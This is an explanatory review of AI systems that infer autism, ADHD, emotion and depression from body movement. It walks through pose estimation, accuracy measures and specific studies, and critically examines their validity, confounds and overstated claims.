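# Inferring Psychological Conditions from Body Movement with AI: Validity, Bias, Consent and the Protection of Children

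## How video of a moving body becomes a psychological label

Psychological inference from body movement means using software to judge a person's developmental, emotional or psychiatric condition from how they move. A camera records someone walking, gesturing or copying a dance, and a program returns a label such as "autism", "sad" or "moderate depression". Clinicians described slow walking and reduced arm swing in depressed patients long before this software existed, and hand flapping and body rocking are among the diagnostic criteria for autism. Computer vision, the branch of AI that extracts information from images, has made it easy to turn such movement into numbers.

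Researchers try to infer developmental, emotional and psychiatric conditions from body movement. The developmental conditions are chiefly autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which begin in childhood. The emotional ones are passing states such as happiness, anger, fear and sadness. Emotion labels often refer to perceived emotion, which is the emotion observers attribute to a person and may differ from what the person feels. Much of the psychiatric work is on depression and its severity. No blood test or scan can definitively identify any of these conditions, so every system has to learn from someone's judgement.

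The same label can also be used for screening, diagnosis or monitoring. Screening decides who needs a fuller assessment. *Screening programmes* (2020), a guide from the World Health Organization's European office, describes it as finding people at higher risk in an apparently healthy population. Diagnosis determines whether a particular person has the condition. Monitoring repeats a measurement on one person to follow change, for example during therapy. *Screening and Diagnostic Testing*, a public health textbook chapter from Oregon State University, notes that screening and diagnosis often use the same test and differ only in context. How much error is tolerable depends a good deal on that context, since a mistaken referral leads to an appointment and some worry for a family, while a mistaken diagnosis can stay on a child's file for years.

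### From camera to skeleton

The first component is the camera. Some laboratories use a depth camera such as Microsoft's Kinect, which projects infrared light to measure the distance to each point of the body. Since about 2017, software has been able to work from ordinary colour video alone, according to *Emotion Recognition from Skeleton Data*, a survey of the field by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025).

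That software performs pose estimation, which means it locates body joints in each video frame and returns their coordinates. In a common design, a neural network estimates how likely each joint is to lie at each point of the image and takes the most likely point as the joint's position. *YOLO26* (2026) describes a widely used scheme with 17 points: nose, eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. Each point has a horizontal coordinate, a vertical coordinate and a value for visibility. Other programs return 25, 32 or 33 points. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports that dedicated estimators now place more than 90% of joints within a set tolerance in everyday footage. The remaining errors include small jitters, but an estimator can also lose a wrist behind the body or swap the left ankle for the right.

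The output is a skeleton sequence, a series of joint positions over time. It leaves out faces, clothes and the room, and every later stage uses only the coordinates. Researchers usually clean the sequence first by shifting it so that the body sits at a fixed origin, rescaling it so that tall and short people are comparable, and smoothing out the jitter.

One minute of video of a child at 30 frames a second contains 1,800 frames. Pose estimation locates 17 joints in each frame, giving 30,600 joint positions, or 61,200 coordinates. A program then reduces these to a handful of features, such as walking speed, stride length, arm swing and sway. A classifier, which is a formula fitted to earlier examples with known labels, combines the features into one score between 0 and 1, for example 0.64. The child is given the label if the score reaches a threshold that somebody has chosen, so a score of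 0.64 leads to the label if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.7.

Real systems follow this outline with variations. *Automatic Infant Movement Assessment Using Pose-LBP Features* describes a method that cuts video of infants into four-second segments and turns the 17 joint tracks of each segment into 289 numbers. In *The 5000 Babies Project*, which looks for early signs of cerebral palsy, the researchers discarded the five points on the face and kept the twelve on the body. The closest match to the one-minute example is a game called Computerised Assessment of Motor Imitation (CAMI). A child copies an avatar's dance-like movements for a minute, and the program compares the two sets of joint movements. The score runs from 0, no imitation, to 1, the standard that a trained researcher reaches. Santra, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) tried the game on 183 children in *Evaluating Computerised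 Assessment of Motor Imitation (CAMI) for identifying autism-specific difficulties*.

### Features that people define and features that a network learns

Hand-defined features have the advantage that anyone can check what they mean. For *Contactless gait-derived features as candidate digital biomarkers of depression severity in adolescents*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded 119 young people walking along a hospital corridor and calculated 15 such features. The left arm's range of swing averaged 0.87 body lengths in the healthy group, 0.59 in those with mild depression and 0.33 in those with moderate to severe depression. A clinician can watch a patient walk and judge whether the figure is plausible.

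A learned feature has no such plain description. Liu and colleagues also trained a graph convolutional network, a type of neural network that treats the joints as points and the limbs as links between them. Each layer recalculates a joint's values from those of related joints and neighbouring frames, and training adjusts the calculation until the output matches the known labels as often as possible. The network may pick up patterns that nobody thought to define, or patterns that have nothing to do with depression, and the output looks the same in both cases.

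Liu and colleagues warn that their analysis of hand-defined features, such as arm swing and speed, does not show what drove the network's decisions. Their data preparation supports this warning. Before training, they subtracted the position of the base of the spine from every joint in every frame, which removes the body's travel along the corridor. The network therefore could not directly access the speed of the pelvis, one of the hand-defined features most closely related to depression scores. It also received at most 50 frames per sequence, less than two seconds of walking.

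A trained network can also replace handwritten rules for cleaning the data. Earlier versions of CAMI used such rules to correct for limb length and camera angle. In *Computerized Assessment of Motor Imitation for Distinguishing Autism in Video (CAMI-2DNet)*, Kinfu, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) trained a network to make these corrections. It splits each skeleton sequence into three sets of numbers, one for the motion, one for the body's shape and one for the viewpoint. They trained it on virtual characters, which let them give the same jump to a short body and a tall one and film it from two sides. Training makes the motion numbers more similar for the same movement and less similar for different movements. The imitation score is calculated from the motion numbers alone, after an alignment step that allows for a child who moves a little late.

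Many systems mix the two approaches. In *CGM*, Aslam, Li and colleagues (2026) set out to detect the repetitive movements typical of autism. They reduced 33 body landmarks to seven points on the upper body and calculated the sample entropy of each point's movement, a hand-defined measure of irregularity. Sample entropy is based on how many similar short stretches of movement remain similar one step later. The fewer that do, the less predictable the movement. The measure steers a neural network towards the joints that move irregularly. The researchers also use it to calculate a severity index, which they propose for monitoring children through therapy.

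Their data also illustrate how a classifier can go wrong without any fault in its design. The 86 clips of autistic children each show a different child, at home or in a rehabilitation setting. All 30 comparison clips used in training come from one recording of one two-year-old, with the camera, lighting and background fixed. A network could separate the two sets quite well by learning what is peculiar to that recording. Aslam and colleagues took precautions, such as scaling the irregularity values within each clip, and the trained model correctly classified 86% of clips from other sessions in the same studio as non-autistic. That result offers some reassurance, but it is little evidence of how the model would perform on typical children filmed at home.

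In medicine more broadly, the difficulty of explaining learned features has slowed their adoption. *Multimodal Fusion of Skeleton Dynamics and Clinical Gait Features* (2026), on cerebral palsy, addresses this by feeding ordinary gait measurements into the model alongside the learned features and marking which joints most influenced the result. Marking the joints can help clinicians spot an absurd model, but it does not explain why those joints should matter.

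### Where the right answers come from

Every classifier needs a reference standard, the assessment that researchers treat as the right answer when they train or test the classifier. For autism this is usually a clinician's diagnosis supported by the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule (ADOS-2), a structured session in which a trained examiner sets activities for the child and codes the child's behaviour. Santra and colleagues used the ADOS-2 for autism. For ADHD they used a psychiatric interview together with the Conners scales, which are questionnaires that parents fill in.

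These sources do not always agree. *A naturalistic, non-invasive method for capturing biometric data during autism evaluations* (Kamal, Hatvani and colleagues, 2026) describes the labelling process in unusual detail, though it deals with faces, gaze and voices instead of gait. Senior clinicians combined direct observation, developmental questionnaires and parent interviews, and their own conclusion prevailed when the instruments conflicted. In the CAMI research, imitation scores among autistic children fell as ADOS-2 scores rose but showed no relation to the parents' questionnaire on autistic traits, so a researcher who tested the imitation scores only against the questionnaire would have reported a failure.

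For depression, Liu and colleagues used the Hamilton scale, on which a psychiatrist rates 17 symptoms. Scores of 0 to 7 placed a participant in the healthy group, 8 to 16 in the mild group, and 17 or more in the moderate-to-severe group. A one-point difference can therefore change which label counts as correct, even if the person's walk is almost the same.

Emotion datasets have weaker evidence behind their labels. In most of those that Lu and colleagues compare, performers acted out an emotion on request, so the label is the emotion they were told to act. For the EMOGAIT dataset, researchers showed 60 people emotional film clips and then filmed them walking. For E-Gait, a collection of 2,177 walks, ten people rated each walk and the majority vote became the label. A system trained on those votes learns to predict how onlookers would judge a walk, which is only indirect evidence of what the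 walker felt.

### Counting the errors

Once a reference standard exists, researchers can count how often the system agrees with it. Suppose the system tests 100 people, 20 of whom have the condition.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| System clears | 4 | 60 | 64 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test clears, here 60 of 80, or 75%. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it depends on how common the condition is in the group tested.

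Overall accuracy in the table is 76%. A system that told everyone they did not have the condition would find no cases but still reach 80%, because 80 of the 100 people do not have it. For this reason, researchers following STARD, a reporting standard for diagnostic research, should report the full cross-tabulation. Researchers often omit it. In a neighbouring field, the review *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis* found many tests with too few published figures to reconstruct the cross-tabulation.

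Changing the threshold to raise sensitivity also tends to lower specificity. A lower threshold catches more of the 20 people with the condition but also flags more of the 80 without it. To evaluate the score without choosing a threshold, researchers report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it (or lower, on a scale like CAMI's, where a low score points to autism). The table has 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs. If the scores order 1,360 of them correctly, the AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

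Readers should check which of these measures a headline figure refers to. Santra and colleagues tried 500 thresholds and report an "80% true positive rate" for telling autistic from neurotypical children. The 80% is the AUROC, not the true positive rate (another name for sensitivity), so it does not mean that the game identifies eight in ten autistic children. A simple classifier using the same scores labelled 71.6% of the children correctly.

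### Accurate measurement and sound inference

All these figures concern the last stage, the label, and don't measure how well the earlier stages capture the movement itself. Small children's movement is hard to capture because they occupy few pixels, they stop, run and wander off, and many will not tolerate markers or sensors on their bodies.

*Validation of markerless video-based gait analysis using pose estimation in toddlers* (Anderson, Stenum and colleagues, 2025) compared pose estimation with an established instrument, a 16-foot walkway fitted with pressure sensors. Of the 112 children, who were 30 months old on average, 77 had autism, 15 were developing typically, and the rest had genetic conditions or other developmental concerns. The children walked up and down the walkway while one camera filmed them from the front at 30 frames a second. OpenPose, a free pose estimation program,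 located 25 points on the body in each frame, and a second program used them to calculate walking speed, step length and step time.

On average, the two methods differed by only 0.04 metres per second in speed, 0.03 metres in step length and 0.01 seconds in step time. The correlation between them was highest for step time (0.96), followed by speed (0.87) and step length (0.79).

The average difference can be small even when individual differences are large, because readings that are too high cancel readings that are too low. For speed, the 95% limits of agreement, the range expected to contain about 95% of individual differences, ran from −0.23 to 0.14 metres per second, so the video could put a child's speed nearly a quarter of a metre per second below the mat's figure. The two methods differed by 0.1 metres per second or more in about a third of trials. Earlier research treats a change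 of 0.04 to 0.1 metres per second as clinically meaningful in older adults, but there is no reliable benchmark for toddlers. On this evidence, the method is better suited to comparing groups of toddlers than to making decisions about one toddler.

The result also depended on video selection and manual work. Anderson and colleagues could use 128 of 192 videos, rejecting the others mainly because the camera was at the wrong angle, the child did not follow the procedure, or the file was missing or damaged. Operators then corrected shoulders and ankles that OpenPose had mixed up, checked the footfalls and entered the distance to the camera. A parent filming with a phone in a hallway would not reproduce those conditions without guidance.

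The study tested measurement only. It did not test whether autistic children could be distinguished from the others by their walk, so its good correlations do not support a system that attempts this. Speed and step length are physical quantities that can be checked with a pressure mat. Autism and sadness are constructs, attributes that theory defines and nobody can observe directly. Whether a movement score captures one of them is a question of construct validity, which better cameras cannot resolve. In the depression research by Liu and colleagues, the healthy participants were on average somewhat older than the depressed ones. Age affects gait, and the analysis did not adjust for it, so even with perfect sensors, part of the difference between the groups could have been due to age.

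## Autism and ADHD inferred from movement

Attempts to infer autism or ADHD from movement build on differences that researchers have also observed without computer vision. Many autistic children find it hard to copy other people's movements, which requires continually turning what they see into action. *Performance on a Specialized Video Game Distinguishes Children with Autism*, a summary from the autism research funder SFARI, reports that autistic children tend to find tasks that depend on visual feedback, such as learning to catch a ball, harder than children with ADHD do. Kinfu and colleagues add that children acquire social skills partly by imitating, which may be why a motor difficulty accompanies a social one.

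Autistic people often plan and control their movements differently too. *Deep Learning Approaches for Classifying Children With and Without Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Mutersbaugh, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports that between 50% and 88% of autistic children have movement-control problems, based on motor tests and parent questionnaires. *Developmental Differences in Reaching-and-Placing Movement and Its Potential in Classifying Children* found that autistic children's hands travelled further in a reaching task than other children's and moved in more separate bursts. Contemporary Pediatrics (2024) reports that about half of autistic people make repetitive movements such as hand flapping, body rocking and turning in circles. Autistic people often describe these movements as a way of coping with sensory overload, anxiety or excitement.

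The link is more direct for ADHD. Ouyang and colleagues (2024) note in *Objective and automatic assessment approach for diagnosing attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder* that fidgeting and restlessness are among the main diagnostic criteria, so software that measures fidgeting is measuring a symptom. But children with the inattentive type show little or no hyperactivity, so a measure of fidgeting is unlikely to identify them.

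### The developers' case

The developers' first argument for these tests is that diagnosis is slow. *Scientists use deep learning to uncover hidden motor signs of neurodivergence* (Dolan, 2025) reports that autism and ADHD assessments, which involve interviews, questionnaires and observation, can take months or years to schedule. Having both conditions can add to the delay. *Digital phenotyping captures autism-associated behaviors in preschool- and school-age autistic children* (Aikat, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) cites research linking ADHD to a later autism diagnosis in about a fifth of children, with average delays of 12 to 20 months. A test that takes a few minutes could help clinicians decide whom to see first, especially in places with few specialists. The team behind one test of reaching movements also foresees screening in schools once it has trained the system on more data (AJMC,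 2025).

Their second argument is that existing methods depend too much on who is observing. Parents' answers to a questionnaire can vary with their education, literacy and mental health. In the United States, paediatricians commonly screen toddlers with a parent questionnaire called the M-CHAT-R/F. *Early detection of autism using digital behavioral phenotyping* (Perochon, Di Martino and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of more than 25,000 children in primary care in which a version of this questionnaire found only 39% of the autistic children. Geraldine Dawson, who helped develop the tablet app SenseToKnow, said in Healio's *app may reduce disparities in early autism detection* (2023) that doctors deciding whether to refer a child should have both a parent's report and an objective measure.

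Both arguments have some merit, but they support less than the developers sometimes suggest. A quick test shortens the queue only if it sorts children accurately, because every false alarm sends another family to the same specialists. Movement can be measured objectively, but the label is still a matter of judgement. The 39% figure does show that the present screening method could be much better.

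### Copying an avatar

The CAMI game, in which a child copies an avatar's movements, has the advantage of having been tested on distinguishing autism from ADHD as well as from typical development. Santra and colleagues tested it on 183 children aged 7 to 13 at a research centre in Baltimore. Sixty-five were neurotypical, 35 had ADHD, 63 had both autism and ADHD, and 20 had autism alone. Each child played two one-minute rounds with different movements while one Kinect camera recorded from the front and another from behind. The researchers averaged the two scores.

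All the children had an IQ of at least 70, so the results may not apply to children with an intellectual disability. The researchers also excluded one autistic child whose imitation score was far above those of the other autistic children. Removing outliers is common, but a diagnostic test based on imitation would miss an autistic child who imitates well.

| Comparison | AUROC | Accuracy of a simple classifier |
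|---|---|---|
| Autistic and neurotypical | 0.80 | 71.6% |
| Autistic and ADHD without autism | 0.70 | 66.4% |
| ADHD without autism and neurotypical | 0.60 | 59.2% |

The researchers report an AUROC of 70% for the comparison with ADHD. The 80% for the comparison with neurotypical children, which SFARI describes as a "success rate", is also an AUROC.

The accuracy figures look even weaker given the sizes of the groups. Autistic children outnumbered children with ADHD alone by more than two to one, so labelling every child in that comparison autistic would have been right about 70% of the time. The classifier gave extra weight to the smaller group, so it was not designed simply to maximise accuracy. Even so, 66.4% is a modest result for the comparison that would matter most in a clinic, where many referred children have one condition or the other.

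Most of the children on the autistic side of that comparison also had ADHD. When Santra and colleagues compared the groups separately, children with both conditions scored clearly lower than children with ADHD alone. Children with autism alone did not differ significantly from children with ADHD alone. The researchers attribute this to the small number of children with autism alone, which is plausible because the gap was nearly as large (0.64 standard deviations, against 0.71 for children with both conditions). Still, the comparison between autism alone and ADHD alone included only 20 autistic children.

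Among autistic children, neither general motor ability nor ADHD symptoms predicted imitation scores once the analysis accounted for autism severity. Neurotypical children with better attention or motor skills tended to imitate better. This suggests that autistic children imitate poorly for reasons other than clumsiness or distraction, although missing data left only about 35 autistic children in that analysis.

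### The same game on ordinary video

A Kinect is specialised equipment, and cleaning its data takes much manual work. The version by Kinfu and colleagues, from the University of Pennsylvania and the Kennedy Krieger Institute in Baltimore, needs only ordinary video. The researchers used recordings of 82 autistic and 103 neurotypical children aged 6 to 12. For 47 of these children, they also had scores from human observers, who marked each movement as accurate or inaccurate, so they could compare the software with the human scoring it is meant to replace.

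On those 47 children, the new system's AUROC for autism was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for the Kinect version and 0.79 for both the human observers and an earlier video version. Kinfu and colleagues suggest that the software did better than the observers because marking each movement only as right or wrong discards small differences in quality. They may be right, but with 47 children a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance.

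The results on the larger dataset are less impressive. In the two rounds that 182 children completed, the AUROC was 0.79 and 0.77. It rose to 0.85 and 0.86 only in repeat rounds, which 54 and 61 children completed. The lower figures are probably the better guide to the system's performance, because they come from about three times as many children. All of the video came from the researchers' own laboratory, and the network was trained on data from the same pool of participants, so the results are weak evidence of how well the system would work on video that a family films at home.

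This version also lacks a comparison with ADHD. Its developers cite the Kinect version's results in distinguishing autism from ADHD, but they have not shown that the video version can do this. In August 2026, the University of Pennsylvania promoted it as "faster, more objective" (Pappas, 2026, *How AI could make autism screening more accessible*). Kinfu and colleagues are more careful in their paper, writing that difficulty with imitation is only one aspect of autism and that the score should complement other assessments.

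### Reaching for a target

Reaching for a target is much less demanding than copying a dance, which takes attention, memory and a willingness to join in. In *Deep learning diagnosis plus kinematic severity assessments of neurodivergent disorders*, Doctor, McKeever and colleagues (2025) studied 92 people, from children to young adults, who had autism, ADHD, both or neither. According to Dolan, each participant touched a target on a screen, drew the hand back and repeated this about 100 times, wearing a glove with a sensor that recorded the hand's motion at millisecond resolution. The researchers trained a neural network to choose among the four diagnostic labels.

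AJMC reports that the network chose the correct label 71.79% of the time when it used the hand's orientation and linear acceleration, the best combination of signals. This is far better than guessing among four labels. Adding the hand's rate of rotation made the result worse. The network was best at recognising neurotypical participants, with an AUROC of up to 0.95, and less reliable for people with both autism and ADHD.

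There are reasons to be cautious about these figures. The researchers did not control for medication, and stimulants prescribed for ADHD can affect movement, so in some cases the network may have detected the medication rather than ADHD. They also excluded 17 people who could not complete the task properly, had unrelated motor impairments or had sensor problems. A clinic would also see such people and would need another way to assess them.

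The result also seems unlikely to carry over to video. The team's leader, the physicist Jorge José, attributes the signal to variations too brief for the eye to notice. A camera at 30 frames a second captures the hand only every 33 milliseconds and could miss much of what the glove recorded.

In a second reaching experiment, *Using deep learning to classify developmental differences in reaching and placing movements*, a network distinguished autistic from typically developing children with 78.1% accuracy, but it distinguished adults from typically developing children with 98% accuracy, mainly by average speed. Age evidently affects reaching much more than autism does. A small difference in age between two groups of children could therefore be mistaken for a difference in diagnosis.

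### Hand flapping in toddlers

Toddlers without autism also flap their hands when they are excited, so whether a child flaps is less informative than how. Stenum, Eiler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Repetitive Hand Flapping Kinematics in Autistic and Non-Autistic Toddlers*, used pose estimation to look for differences in the movement. Petrova (2026), in *Artificial intelligence reveals subtle movement differences in autistic toddlers*, reports that the researchers used recordings, more than twenty years old, of 28 toddlers aged 13 to 16 months, half of whom were later diagnosed with autism at around age three. For each child, they analysed three minutes in which an examiner blew bubbles, measuring the number of flaps per second and the height of each flap relative to the length of the child's torso.

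In a comparison of individual flaps, the toddlers who later received a diagnosis moved their hands further up and down than the other toddlers, but the speed of flapping did not differ. The difference in vertical movement was no longer statistically significant when the researchers averaged each child's flaps.

The researchers explain that a toddler may flap vigorously one minute and gently the next, and that averaging hides the extremes. This is a good reason to study individual movements, but a screening test has to reach a decision about a child. Analysing each flap separately also gives more weight to children who flap often, unless the statistics correct for it. With 14 children in each group, a few who flap often could have a large influence on the result. Half of the comparison children had an older autistic sibling, which may have made the groups more alike and hidden a real difference.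 The finding is worth further research but does not yet support screening.

### Fidgeting in the consulting room

The simplest measurement in this field, pixel subtraction, has produced the highest accuracy. In *Objective approach to diagnosing attention deficit hyperactivity disorder by using pixel subtraction* (2024), Chiu, Lee and colleagues used video of 43 children with ADHD and 42 without, recorded by a fixed camera in a paediatric neurologist's consulting room in Taiwan. The children's average age was about seven and a half. The reference standard was a diagnosis under the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual.

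Software subtracts one frame from the next within a rectangle around the seated child and counts the pixels that have changed markedly, without using pose estimation. The count is close to zero when the child sits still and high when the child sways or swivels on the chair. From the first four minutes of each visit, Chiu and colleagues calculated the average amount of movement, its variance and its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it was. Their best classifier correctly labelled 90.24% of the children, with a sensitivity of 88.85%, a specificity of 91.75% and an AUROC of 0.94.

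Another study from the same hospital found a nearly identical result using pose estimation. Ouyang and colleagues compared 48 children with ADHD and 48 without, and found that one feature, the variance of the right thigh's angle, distinguished the two groups with 91.03% accuracy. The variance averaged about 158 in the ADHD group and 15 in the other. The two papers share several authors, a camera model and an ethics approval number, and they may well share patients, so this result may not be independent confirmation of the other.

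The comparison group is the main weakness of both papers. The children without ADHD had come to the neurologist with headaches, epilepsy or dizziness, and some may have sat unusually still because they felt unwell. More importantly, a doctor would not struggle to tell these children from those with ADHD, as they might with an anxious child, an autistic child, or a lively child whose teacher has asked for an assessment. Accuracy of about 90% therefore shows that children with diagnosed ADHD moved more than other neurology patients during a consultation, but not that fidgeting can decide a difficult diagnosis.

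### Home videos and facial expression

Many developers hope to use videos that parents record at home. *Balancing Human and AI Features for Digital Autism Diagnostics from Home Videos* (Rasool and colleagues, November 2026) tested this idea on 100 videos from an app called GuessWhat?, half showing autistic children and half neurotypical ones. Software assigned one of seven emotion categories to the face in each frame, and a classifier used the results to predict autism. The study shows how automated feature extraction can fail in ordinary footage, but it is not evidence about body movement because the features were facial.

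With the software's features alone, the AUROC was 0.54, barely better than guessing. The researchers then had vetted crowd workers annotate the features that the software was unsure of or could not produce. At the strictest setting, these annotations replaced the software's features in 597 of 1,000 frames, and the AUROC was 0.76. Average sensitivity rose from 0.51 at the loosest setting to 0.66 at the strictest. Rasool and colleagues call the findings exploratory and do not claim that the human annotations alone caused the improvement. A system that needs people to label more than half its frames is still some way from automatic screening. *Early Detection Methods for Autism Spectrum Disorder* lists camera angle, hidden limbs, lighting and cluttered backgrounds among the difficulties of tracking bodies in home video.

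### SenseToKnow: gaze, face and head movement together

SenseToKnow measures movement along with other behaviour. A child watches short films on a tablet and pops bubbles in a touchscreen game while the tablet's front camera records the child's face. Software extracts 23 features, including where the child looks, how the face and head move, how often the child blinks and whether the child responds to their name.

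In the app's main trial, Perochon and colleagues gave it to 475 toddlers aged 17 to 36 months at routine check-ups, where screening normally happens. Forty-nine later received an autism diagnosis, and 98 had a developmental or language delay without autism. The researchers counted the other 328 as neurotypical, but these toddlers had no ADOS-2 scores, so the group could include some undiagnosed autistic children. The table gives the results for autistic versus neurotypical toddlers.

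| Features used | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.90 | 87.8% | 80.8% |
| Head movements | 0.86 | 87.8% | 74.4% |
| Facing the screen | 0.84 | 87.8% | 65.9% |
| Gaze | 0.78 | 63.3% | 85.4% |
| Complexity of facial movement | 0.76 | 63.3% | 82.9% |
| Response to name | 0.66 | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Touchscreen game | 0.58 | 79.6% | 39.0% |

Head movement alone did almost as well as all the features together. This is some of the best evidence that movement carries information about autism, but it is less clear what the head movement reflects, since a toddler who loses interest in a film also turns away from it. An earlier study, *Atypical postural control can be detected via computer vision analysis in toddlers*, partly addresses this problem by measuring head movement only while toddlers were paying attention. The 22 autistic toddlers still moved their heads more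 than the other 82.

The app's AUROC fell to 0.86 when autistic toddlers were compared with all the non-autistic toddlers, and to 0.83 when they were compared only with those who had a developmental or language delay. Even the best version would raise many false alarms. Among the autistic and neurotypical toddlers in the trial, 40.6% of those the app flagged were autistic, but Perochon and colleagues estimate that the figure would be 8.8% at the rate of autism in the general population. Including the toddlers with delays lowered these figures to 32.5% and 8.2%. Adding the parent questionnaire raised the population estimate from 8.8% to 19.7%, which supports Dawson's case for using the two together.

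A commentary on the trial raised the concern that the app might detect developmental differences in general. Aikat and colleagues addressed this in August 2026 with a different group, also of 183 children, aged 3 to 8. Of these, 41 were neurotypical, 48 had ADHD, 53 had autism and 41 had both. Children who took stimulants stopped for 24 hours beforehand. In an analysis that considered both diagnoses together, adjusted for age and corrected for the number of tests, autism was associated with 21 of the 23 features and ADHD with none.

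The differences between the diagnostic groups were less clear-cut. Eight features separated children with autism alone from those with ADHD alone, including the complexity of head movement and how often children faced the screen during films with people in them (82% of the time for autism, 94% for ADHD). The rate of head movement did not reliably separate these two groups. No feature separated autistic children with ADHD from those without it, so the autism signal persisted when a child had both conditions, but the app's measurements could not identify which autistic children had ADHD.

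Princeton Engineering said in a publicity release, *Digital screening tool distinguishes autism from ADHD*, that the app "reliably identifies autism" in children who have ADHD. The paper does not support this. Aikat and colleagues compared group averages and state that they did not design the study to classify individual children. The groups also differed in developmental level. On a scale where 100 is average, the neurotypical children scored 116 and the children with autism alone scored 83. The researchers adjusted for age but not for this gap, and acknowledge that it could account for part of the difference they found.

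### Common ground and conflicting results

Nearly all of these researchers compared children who had already been diagnosed with children who plainly did not have the condition. The SenseToKnow trial in primary care is the main exception. When researchers included a harder comparison, such as autism against ADHD or developmental delay, performance fell. This matters because children who come for an assessment usually have some difficulty, and the clinician has to work out which one.

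The results for ADHD seem to conflict. Children with ADHD were hard to distinguish from neurotypical children in the CAMI game, with an AUROC of 0.60, yet the consulting-room videos gave 0.94. The comparison groups may explain part of the gap, but the situation probably explains more, because a lively game gives a restless child something to do and a conversation between adults does not. Aikat and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single session. Children with ADHD moved their heads more than neurotypical children during films without people, but not during social films. A movement score for ADHD may therefore depend heavily on what the child is doing.

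Studies also differ on the more basic question of what autistic movement looks like. José describes autistic people's reaching as more random than that of neurotypical people, and his team found the most distinctive patterns in those with the most severe symptoms. Aslam and colleagues likewise treat irregular movement as a sign of the repetitive behaviour they want to detect. Yet Aikat and colleagues found that autistic children's head movements were less complex, and so more predictable, than those of children with ADHD. These findings can all be true, because the researchers measured different parts of the body over different timescales and with different formulas. But they rule out a simple rule that irregular movement indicates autism, and evidence for one of these measures does not support a system built on another.

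## Emotion and depression inferred from gait and gesture

Researchers can check a movement score for autism against a clinician's diagnosis. For emotion, they first have to decide what to detect, because a word like "sad" can refer to several things about the same person.

Suppose Ana, who is 16, walks down a school corridor after failing an exam. Her disappointment is her felt emotion. She doesn't want to talk about it, so she lifts her head and smiles at her friends, and the cheerfulness she shows is her displayed emotion. A teacher down the corridor thinks she looks content, which is the perceived emotion, though another teacher might see something else. Ana has also been low for most of the week without quite knowing why. Psychologists call this kind of longer, less focused state a mood.

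A DSM-5 diagnosis of depressive disorder requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, with significant distress or difficulty in daily life. At least one of the symptoms must be depressed mood (or, in children and adolescents, irritable mood) or a loss of interest or pleasure.

A camera records only how Ana moves. Software can learn to predict her feelings, her teacher's impression or a psychiatrist's diagnosis from that recording, but each needs its own labels, and predicting one well is little evidence that the software can predict the others. A system trained on onlookers' impressions would probably classify Ana as content, which would count as correct when checked against those impressions, even though she is unhappy.

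### How researchers label a walk

The simplest way to label movement by emotion is to tell people which emotion to act. For the dataset used in *Emotion Recognition by Body Movement Representation* (2017), eight professional actors walked along a U-shaped path while performing anger, fear, joy, sadness or a neutral state, and the instruction became the label. The researchers know what each actor meant to convey, but unlike Ana, who wants to hide her emotion, an actor wants the audience to recognise it. Lu and colleagues add that five untrained men also walked at slow, normal and fast speeds, which helps researchers identify differences caused by speed alone.

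Other researchers try to induce emotion by showing people film clips before they walk, as in the EMOGAIT dataset. The walkers may well feel something, but a label taken from the film is the emotion the film was meant to arouse, and the feeling can fade before the walk begins.

A third method is to ask onlookers what emotion they see. For *Identifying Emotions from Walking Using Affective and Deep Features*, Randhavane, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019) recruited 24 people on a university campus to build a dataset called EWalk. The volunteers walked towards a camera from seven metres away, and the researchers suggested emotions for them to imagine feeling. The researchers then hid the walkers' faces and showed the videos to people recruited online, who rated how happy, angry, sad or neutral each walker seemed. At least ten people rated each walk on a five-point scale, and any emotion with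 an average rating above 3.5 became a label, whatever emotion the researchers had suggested. The researchers left walks with more than one label out of the training data.

Randhavane and colleagues say they study perceived emotion for two reasons. Nobody can ask a person filmed from a distance how they feel, and people are sometimes unaware of an emotion or unable to put it into words. The second reason is a fair criticism of self-reports, but if someone cannot say what they feel, ten strangers watching them walk with their face hidden are unlikely to know better. The paper also lists security and law enforcement among the fields that need automatic emotion recognition. In those fields, a wrong guess about someone's feelings could do real harm.

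Most clips in the widely used E-Gait dataset were recorded for other purposes, with 1,835 of the 2,177 coming from a database of human locomotion. Lyu, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Stream Multi-Feature Fusion with Temporal Robustness for Gait Emotion Recognition*, report that these clips show people jogging and running as well as walking. The dataset's labels come from the votes of ten raters, who may have responded mostly to speed when labelling a jogger happy, sad, angry or neutral.

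Published descriptions of the other 342 clips conflict. Lyu and colleagues describe people who walked while thinking of the four emotions, but Lu and colleagues trace the clips to four older collections. The difference matters for knowing whether the walkers felt an emotion, acted it or only seemed to show it.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Randhavane and colleagues report an accuracy of 80.07% on a mixture of their own walk data and older recordings. This measures agreement with the online raters, not with what the walkers felt. They also split the walks at random, so the same person's walks could appear in both the training and test data.

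Recent models reach about 90% accuracy on E-Gait. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report 90.37% in *CGTGait*, and Lyu and colleagues report 89.91%. Both teams tested on a tenth of the clips, or about 218, so their results differ by a single clip. One label covers 1,160 of the 2,177 clips, so a program that always gave that label would be right 53% of the time. Neither team says that it kept the people in the test clips out of the training clips.

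Lyu and colleagues found that their model was especially prone to confusing anger with sadness, which they attribute to the shorter clips, some only about a second long. Yet these two emotions should be among the easiest to separate, since studies of gait usually describe angry walking as fast and forceful and sad walking as slow.

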